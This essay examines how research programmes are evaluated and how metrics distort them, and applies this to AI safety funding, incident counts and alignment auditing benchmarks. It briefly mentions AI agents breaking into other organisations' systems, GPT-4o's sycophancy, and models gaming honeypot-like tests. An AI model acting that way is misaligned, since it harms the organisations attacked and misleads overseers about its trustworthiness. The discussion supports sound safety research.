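Another National Academies committee had given similar advice in 1999, in *Evaluating Federal Research Programs*. A new law required agencies to report on their performance each year, and the committee advised them to have experts judge basic research by its quality, relevance and leadership. Leadership meant how the work compared with the best in the world. The 2008 study kept quality and relevance but replaced leadership with performance, meaning useful results delivered on time and with little waste.

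A programme can do well on all three of the 1999 criteria without making anyone safer. In early 2024 a panel could reasonably have rated research on sparse autoencoders as high in quality, relevant to safety and among the best in the world. A year later, simple probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. An evaluator of applied safety research should also ask, as the NIOSH committees did, whether anyone outside the programme has used the results.

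### Cancer research and the date of the verdict

Deaths from cancer are far better recorded than hearing loss, and experts still disagreed about whether research was reducing them. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer*, examined American data from 1950 to 1982. Different measures gave very different impressions:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–1982 | +56% |
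| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | 1962–1982 | +8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | 1973–1981 | +8.5% |
| Five-year survival, relative to the general population | 1973–1978 | +5.1% |

The last two rows cover only white Americans. The first three differ because the population was growing and getting older. To remove the effect of ageing, Bailar and Smith gave each age group a fixed weight:

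adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the death rates in each age group, and the weights are each group's share of the US population in 1980.

The National Cancer Institute, the main government funder, emphasised survival rates, which were improving. Bailar and Smith preferred the adjusted death rate because survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose 100 people have dangerous cancers and 40 of them are alive five years later. Screening then finds 25 more people with growths that look like cancer but would never have harmed them. The survival rate rises from 40% to 52% (65 out of 125), although the same 60 people die.

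Bailar and Smith judged progress against cancer in the United States mainly by the age-adjusted death rate, which had risen 8% since 1950. They called 35 years of effort focused largely on treatment "a qualified failure" and recommended a shift towards research on prevention. Some colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer, which was rising because of smoking. Excluding it turned the 8% increase into a 13% fall. But when Bailar and Smith also excluded stomach and cervical cancer, which had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment, the change was less than 1%.

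Critics replied that it was too early to tell. One letter to the journal pointed out that the intensive national programme had begun only in 1972, and that for many cancers the deaths of 1982 reflected treatment from 1972 to 1975 or earlier. The oncologist Ezra Greenspan added that doctors did not widely use chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery until the 1980s, and that patients typically lived at least seven years after diagnosis. Another letter reported that death rates had already fallen in every age group under 50.

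The adjusted cancer death rate began to fall in 1991, nine years after the data ended, but the fall was small at first. In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) still found the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing". They calculated a decline of 1% between 1991 and 1994, while the National Cancer Institute (1997) had earlier announced one of 2.6%. By 2022 the rate was about a third below its peak.

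Goddard and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2024 that prevention, screening and treatment had averted about 5.9 million American deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. They credited about 80% of this to prevention and screening, above all to less smoking, and the remaining 1.2 million or so to treatment. Bailar and Smith were right about where most of the gains would come from, but their verdict on treatment now looks too harsh. Research doesn't deserve all the credit for that 80%. Scientists had to discover that smoking causes lung cancer, but taxes, laws and smokers' own decisions also helped reduce smoking.

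The two studies also measured different things. Bailar and Smith tracked the actual death rate, and acknowledged that it might have been higher without the research. Goddard and colleagues used models to estimate how many people would have died without the advances. This is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but the estimate depends on the models.

The campaign against smoking looked like a failure in 1986 if judged by deaths alone, because lung cancer deaths were still rising. One critic of Bailar and Smith's article therefore called attempts to educate people about smoking "fruitless". Bailar and Smith disagreed because they had looked at an intermediate outcome, smoking itself, which was declining. Researchers had firmly established that smoking causes lung cancer, so deaths would probably fall too, and they later did.

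### Where AI differs

AI safety has few intermediate outcomes as dependable as a fall in smoking. Evaluators using the NIOSH method accepted lower exposure to a hazard as evidence of less disease, but only where the link between the two was well described. Decades of medical records had established such a link between asbestos and lung cancer. Nobody has a comparable record connecting, for example, a model's score on a deception test to harm in later use. An AI developer's adoption of a safety method is an intermediate outcome, but it may not be a "well-accepted" one, since almost every developer adopted RLHF and researchers still disagree about whether that made the world safer.

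AI systems also change much faster than hazards such as asbestos. Asbestos affects the lungs the same way now as it did in 1950, so an old study is still useful. Developers replace their models within months, so a five-year study of the harm a model caused would describe a system that hardly anyone still used. Navaie lists this lack of stable conditions among the reasons why AI safety can't borrow a numerical target from aviation. People can also use a general-purpose model in effectively unlimited ways, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it will fail.

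The worst possible harms have no precedent, and an evaluator can learn very little from their absence. Suppose a research programme, if it works, would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. That would be a major achievement, but the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% if the programme worked and 82% if it didn't. An evaluator who began 50% confident that the programme worked would be only about 53% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

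### Incident counts as an outcome measure

Smaller incidents are more frequent and might provide the missing record. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, including Hugging Face's. A count of such disclosures can't yet serve as an outcome measure for safety research, because that would require a fixed definition of an incident, complete reporting and a measure of how much the agents are used.

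Without a definition of an incident, nobody can say whether the Hugging Face hack was one incident, one for each agent that took part or one for each system they entered. The definition also has to stay the same from year to year, or whoever keeps the count has to recalculate the earlier figures. It would be best to start with something narrow and serious, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Workplace safety offers some support for this, because the United States comprehensively counts fatal injuries at work, but its records of other injuries and of illnesses are fragmented and incomplete.

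Complete reporting is harder, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Reported breast cancer cases similarly jumped in 1974, after the wives of the US president and vice president disclosed that they had the disease and a campaign encouraged women to get screened. Deaths did not change noticeably, and Bailar and Smith concluded that the disease had not really become more common. Suppose AI incidents fall from 100 to 60 in a year while the share that developers detect and report rises from 20% to 50%. The published count would rise from 20 to 30, and safety would seem to be getting worse.

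Comparing two independent searches can show roughly how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in its logs, an outside team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer found 12 of the outside team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two searches found 58 different incidents, so they missed about 42. The true total is probably higher, because obvious incidents are likely to turn up on both lists. The outside assessors that OpenAI has invited could run the second search if the company gave them access to the logs.

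Finally, the count has to allow for how much people use AI and what they use it for. Invented figures show how much this can matter:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of supervised work by agents | 9 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million supervised hours | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hours of unsupervised work by agents | 1 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million unsupervised hours | 10 | 8 |
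| Total incidents | 19 | 176 |
| Incidents per million hours | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Incidents per million hours, adjusted to the first year's mix of work | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The total rises ninefold and the simple rate more than doubles, even though both kinds of work have become 20% safer. The last row corrects for this, just as Bailar and Smith corrected for age. Calculating it would require developers to publish how many hours their agents work and how many of those hours are unsupervised.

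An adjusted rate would still not show why agents had become safer. Developers might have adopted a new training method or just given agents fewer permissions. An evaluator could compare developers that adopted the method early with those that adopted it later, and check whether each developer's incident rate fell soon after adoption. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, this comparison would detect only a large effect. It would also provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe unless catastrophes have the same causes as smaller incidents.

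## How does measuring a research programme change what it does?

A count of incidents or papers that is a fair guide at first can become a poor one, because people change what they do once the count matters to them. A developer that loses customers whenever it reports an incident might make its agents safer, or it might search its logs less carefully.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a more general problem in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. Officials adopt rules to serve some purpose, but following the rules can become the purpose, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called this the displacement of goals. One example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials ruled that he couldn't become a citizen because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of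 continuous US residence he needed.

Goal displacement doesn't require any numbers, since Balchen's officials were applying a rule. Writers often run it together with three other problems that do involve numbers:

| Problem | What goes wrong | How it could happen if a funder counts papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | The measure was a poor guide from the start | The number of papers never had much to do with progress, even before anyone counted them |
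| Goodhart's law | A statistical relationship breaks down when someone uses it for control | The best teams used to publish most, but once papers bring money the weaker teams publish just as much |
| Campbell's law | Using an indicator for decisions corrupts the indicator and distorts the work | Teams split one result into three papers and drop projects that take years |
| Goal displacement | People come to treat a means as the purpose | Researchers sincerely believe that a year with many papers was a good year |

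The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about social programmes in the same decade. In one of Campbell's cases, a school district in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that the evidence for the law was mostly anecdotal.

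A funder needs to know which of these problems it has. A better measure fixes mismeasurement, but it may not help for long against Campbell's law, because people will adapt to the new measure too. Goal displacement may continue even after the measure is dropped, if researchers have stopped asking what their papers are for.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), explains how this can happen even when everybody behaves sensibly. It models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure.

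Suppose a safety researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. The funder can count the researcher's papers but can't see how carefully the researcher checks the results. The work is worthless without both writing and checking, so let its value be the hours spent writing multiplied by the hours spent checking.

| Pay | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
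| Salary plus a bonus for papers | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary, the researcher has no reason to prefer either task, so divides the time as the funder asks. With the bonus, an hour of writing pays more than an hour of checking and is no more tiring, so the researcher works longer, spends all that time writing and produces nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under assumptions like these, any bonus for the measured task is worse than none.

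The result is this extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same hours. In a more general version of the model, for a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of papers is:

best bonus = W − s × U

W is the value of an extra hour of writing, U is the value of an extra hour of checking, and s is the number of hours of checking the researcher gives up for each extra hour of writing.

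| Value of an hour's writing | Value of an hour's checking | Checking given up per hour of writing | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 0.5 hours | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | 0.5 hours | −$50 |
| $100 | $100 | −0.2 hours | $120 |

In the middle row, the funder would do best to pay researchers less when they publish more. In the bottom row, writing a paper leads the researcher to check more, so the funder should reward papers by more than they are worth on their own. To decide whether to reward papers, a funder therefore needs to know how writing them affects the work it doesn't see.

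Funders seldom pay safety researchers by the paper, but a long list of publications works much like a bonus if it helps to win the next grant. The model also assumes that people will do some unmeasured work without extra pay. That is plausible for researchers who joined the field because they were worried about AI, but less so for those who came for the money.

The researcher in this model still knows what the work is for. Pay alone explains the change, so dropping the bonus would reverse it. If the researcher's idea of good work had also changed, as in Merton's account, dropping the bonus might not be enough.

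### Evidence from other research funders

The best-known test comes from Australia, where in the 1990s the government began distributing some university research money by a formula that counted publications. Each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 to a university from 1995 to 2000, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it, as Butler (2003) describes in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*.

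The funding formula took no account of quality, so the extra papers would probably go mainly to journals that are easy to get into. Butler found in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index had grown by 25% in a decade. But Australia had dropped from sixth among 11 rich countries for citation impact in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap between it and the ninth was widening. Butler concluded that the formula had produced more papers with less impact.

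Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalysed the case in 2017 and found that the available data contradicted the claim of declining impact, and that even a reconstruction of Butler's own data hardly supported it. By their account, Australian research improved in quality as well as quantity after the change.

The dates are a problem for Butler too. Publications entered the formula in 1995, so most of the fall in the rankings between 1988 and 1993 can't have been a response to that change, although universities may have anticipated it towards the end of that period.

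A fall in average impact wouldn't prove that anything valuable had been lost, either. Suppose a department writes ten papers that receive ten citations each, then adds three weak papers that receive two each. Its average drops from 10 to about 8.2, but it still has the ten good papers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts damage in the form of fewer good papers, and a lower average doesn't show whether that has happened or the department has only added a few weak ones.

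Norway tried to avoid the problem by giving more weight to better publications. One study concluded that this had worked better than Australia's plain count, but van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, replied that the study's own evidence supported the opposite conclusion. National comparisons may be too crude to settle the question. In an article for ScienceNordic, Sandström and Van den Besselaar report that the amount of funding accounts for nearly 70% of the differences between countries in highly cited research, which leaves about 30% for funding formulas, university autonomy, academic freedom and everything else.

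The evidence on cash rewards is slightly clearer. In 2011 Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan examined papers that researchers in 30 countries had sent to the journal *Science* over the previous decade. Researchers submitted considerably more papers where they could earn cash bonuses, but *Science* didn't clearly accept more of them, so most of the extra papers seem to have been rejected. A count is harder to inflate if somebody independent decides what goes into it, though measuring then takes up that person's time too.

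In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade a selection of each university's research every six or seven years, and the grades help to distribute about £2 billion a year. The 2021 exercise cost an estimated £471 million, between 3% and 4% of seven years' funding, up from an estimated £246 million in 2014. Universities bore most of that cost, largely in staff time. Researchers also adjusted to the timetable. Moqi Groen-Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that British academics published more just before a REF deadline, and that these papers later attracted fewer citations. That suggests some of them rushed, but the work might have been no better a year later.

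There is good evidence that researchers produce more of whatever their funders count, and much weaker evidence that the quality of their research suffers. Quality could still be suffering, because most of these studies measure it by citations and would miss damage to work that citations don't reflect, such as checking a result and deciding not to publish it.

### Relabelling existing work as safety research

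An AI researcher who wants safety funding can start working on safety or can describe existing work as safety research. In their review of the 2015 Future of Life Institute competition, Open Philanthropy staff said they had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. They gave no count and named no projects, so this is only an informed suspicion.

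The same review also classed eight of the 37 grants as going to people and organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar projects without the competition. Many of them already cared about safety, so they weren't relabelling their work, but as with relabelling, the funder may have paid for work that would have happened anyway.

In 2020, Kyle Myers used scientists' responses to NIH calls for research on particular topics to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. Even a small change required a substantial amount of expected funding. Open Philanthropy's staff were surprised by how little many of the competition's projects cost. A grant of around $60,000 a year would not have covered one graduate student.

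Suppose such a grant is worth $180,000 over three years. If moving to a new problem would cost a researcher the equivalent of $250,000 in lost time and missed papers, while rewriting the introduction to an existing project takes a week, the researcher gains only by relabelling. A $400,000 grant would make moving worthwhile, but relabelling would still cost less. More money therefore isn't enough unless the funder can tell a relabelled project from a new one.

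Computer scientists can probably change topics more cheaply than biologists, who may have to set up new laboratories or breed new animals. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. Relabelled research may be good safety research, but the funder's money did little to change what researchers did.

A funder could test for relabelling with papers it already has. It could pair a paper each grantee wrote before the grant with one they wrote after it, remove the dates and introductions, and ask reviewers which one the grant paid for. Reviewers who guessed would get about 20 of 40 pairs right, and would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. Researchers' interests also change without a grant, so the funder should run the same test on applicants it rejected.

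### Money moved, papers and placements

AI safety organisations often report how much money they have moved, how many papers they have published or how many people they have placed in jobs. They could start to pursue any of these numbers instead of progress, but test scores are the only measure documented to have misled people in this field.

| Measure | How it could replace progress | Evidence in AI safety |
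|---|---|---|
| Money moved | A funder approves weaker or larger grants to reach a total | Suspicion only |
| Papers | Teams choose quick projects that are easy to publish | Suspicion, with some support from other fields |
| Placements | Programmes pick people who would get the jobs anyway | Programmes do pick such people, but nobody has shown that the published rates are why |
| Test scores | Teams improve the score and not the property behind it | Documented for sparse autoencoders and for training on situations like the test |

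Urgent problems and good applications would make a funder's spending grow rapidly, so rapid growth doesn't show that spending has become its goal. It would be more worrying if approval standards fell after the funder announced a spending target, or if grants bunched up at the end of the year. A funder could check for both in its own records.

Placement rates include people who would have found jobs anyway. For example, one training programme might admit 100 people, 75 of whom would have found safety jobs without it, and place 80. Another might admit 100 people, 30 of whom would have found safety jobs without it, and place 50. The first has the higher placement rate, 80% against 50%, but it has added five people to the field while the second has added 20. American employment offices had this problem when they rated staff by the number of people they placed. The staff concentrated on the easiest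 cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

A programme that mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, as MATS does, should publish how much time it saves them, because its placement rate would look good even if it saved them none.

### Should alignment auditing have a score to improve?

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that alignment research has too little measurement, whereas most worries about measurement assume that a field has too much. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the measure used by people who design AI architectures, who can see whether a new design predicts text better for the same computing power and agree that this is roughly what progress means.

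The proposal is that auditing researchers should build tools that help AI agents find hidden faults in a standard set of models. Anthropic had already tried a version of this by giving auditing agents different tools, running the same exercise many times and comparing how often the agents succeeded. Interpretability tools and a flexible search of the training data helped most.

Marks gives four reasons for wanting such a score. New researchers don't know what to work on, so it's hard to expand the field. Nobody can tell which approaches are working, so people argue about it. A few influential researchers end up deciding what matters, although they disagree with each other. And a team learns whether its project was any good only from how people receive the finished paper.

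Richard Ngo, who also objected to choosing research by its theory of change, disagreed strongly. Ngo argued that great science produces new ways of thinking that nobody can score against the old ones, and suggested that if physics had adopted a score after Galileo, it would have missed most of what came later. Ngo also argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. On this view, the four problems are signs of health. Junior researchers should be unsure what to work on because the subject is confusing, and learning to judge research for themselves is a large part of becoming good at it.

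Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said the same of badly chosen concrete problems. The post proposed a particular metric rather than calling for people to invent metrics in general, so a critic should explain what is wrong with that one. Marks added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did by building the atomic bomb.

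Marks has the stronger argument, because Ngo's examples would count equally against any metric. But two other researchers criticised this metric specifically. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the planted faults might be too unlike the kinds of misalignment that matter most. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so provoking them and watching what they do works well. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most, so a field could spend years getting better at the easier problem.

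Fabien Roger thought small improvements in the score would mean little, because a method tends either to expose a given fault almost every time or to miss it completely. The average score doesn't show this. With ten test models, a tool that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% on all of them improves the average by 10 points, and so does a tool that raises it from 0% to 100% on one model where every other method had failed. Most auditors would much rather have the second tool. Marks took the continuous score more seriously than Roger did, but was open to changing position. Publishing the result for each model separately would address most of this objection and take almost no extra work.

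Roger and Marks agreed that building good test models is the hardest and most important work. Marks estimated that the first such model took 8 to 12 months of a full-time researcher's work, and that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies most directly here. If the field gives credit for raising the score, people will build tools, and too few will do the slow work of making the tests resemble real dangers. Test builders would need to get credit some other way.

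When Marks made the proposal, there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and Anthropic's team had to use it both to develop its agents and to evaluate them. Marks therefore claimed only that this was the right kind of score for measuring progress. That caution seems right, and the shortage of test models is a good reason to build more before anyone ties funding to the score.

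### Which remedies are likely to work?

Several measures are safer than one if they fail in different ways. An auditing team might track its success rate on planted faults, its number of false alarms and whether outsiders can use its tool. But using more measures doesn't remove the incentive to chase whichever is easiest to improve. In the simple case with the 40-hour week, the researcher would do both tasks only if an extra hour of each paid exactly the same. It is therefore safer to use several measures to inform a judgement than to combine them in a published formula.

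Hidden tests stop people from teaching to particular questions, as the Texarkana contractors did. They do less to stop people from preparing for a type of question. Anthropic's training on honeypot-like situations, for example, produced good scores without making the model much more trustworthy elsewhere. So a funder needs to change the kinds of fault in the test models as well as the models themselves. At Marks's estimate, ten new test models a year would take 15 to 30 months of work, or roughly one to three full-time researchers, which is cheap for a field that spends over a billion dollars a year. Scores from different years would no longer be comparable, so each year somebody should also run an old tool on the new tests.

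Researchers who know what is wrong with a test model may also nudge their auditing agents towards it without meaning to, as Marks points out. This matters because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right suspicion, and confirming it is fairly easy. The people who set up the agents therefore shouldn't know what is wrong with the model.

Using measures only for learning has the strongest theoretical support, because it resembles paying a fixed salary in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Campbell's example from Chicago gives it some practical support too. People there distrusted the voting figures, despite their elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for anything.

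Researchers will suspect that a funder remembers what they told it when it decides whom to fund. The funder could ask an outside group to collect the detailed results and pass on only advice to the team and only totals to the funder. It could also commit to a problem for several years and expect some approaches to fail. Campbell recommended something similar for social programmes, because advocates who promise that one solution will work have good reason to fear an honest evaluation. Critics answered that a leader who sounds doubtful will get a half-hearted effort, but researchers are more used than most people to work that may fail.

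Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A laboratory could set targets for the team that maintains its red-teaming tools, and pay a salary with no targets to the people who study whether the tests are realistic. This works only if the two jobs can be separated, which is hard when the same researcher writes papers and checks them.

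Finally, somebody should check the measures on a fixed schedule. Suppose that in the first year, 12 of the 20 auditing tools that raised the score also find real faults in released models that other checks had missed. If only 4 of 20 do so two years later, the score has lost much of its value, and the funder should replace it. For the real faults, Marks suggests using problems that came to light after release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Auditing agents would have to find these problems without being able to look up the answer.

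An outsider is the best person to do this, because the people whose scores have been rising have little reason to look for problems. An outside evaluator found out what the Texarkana contractors were doing.
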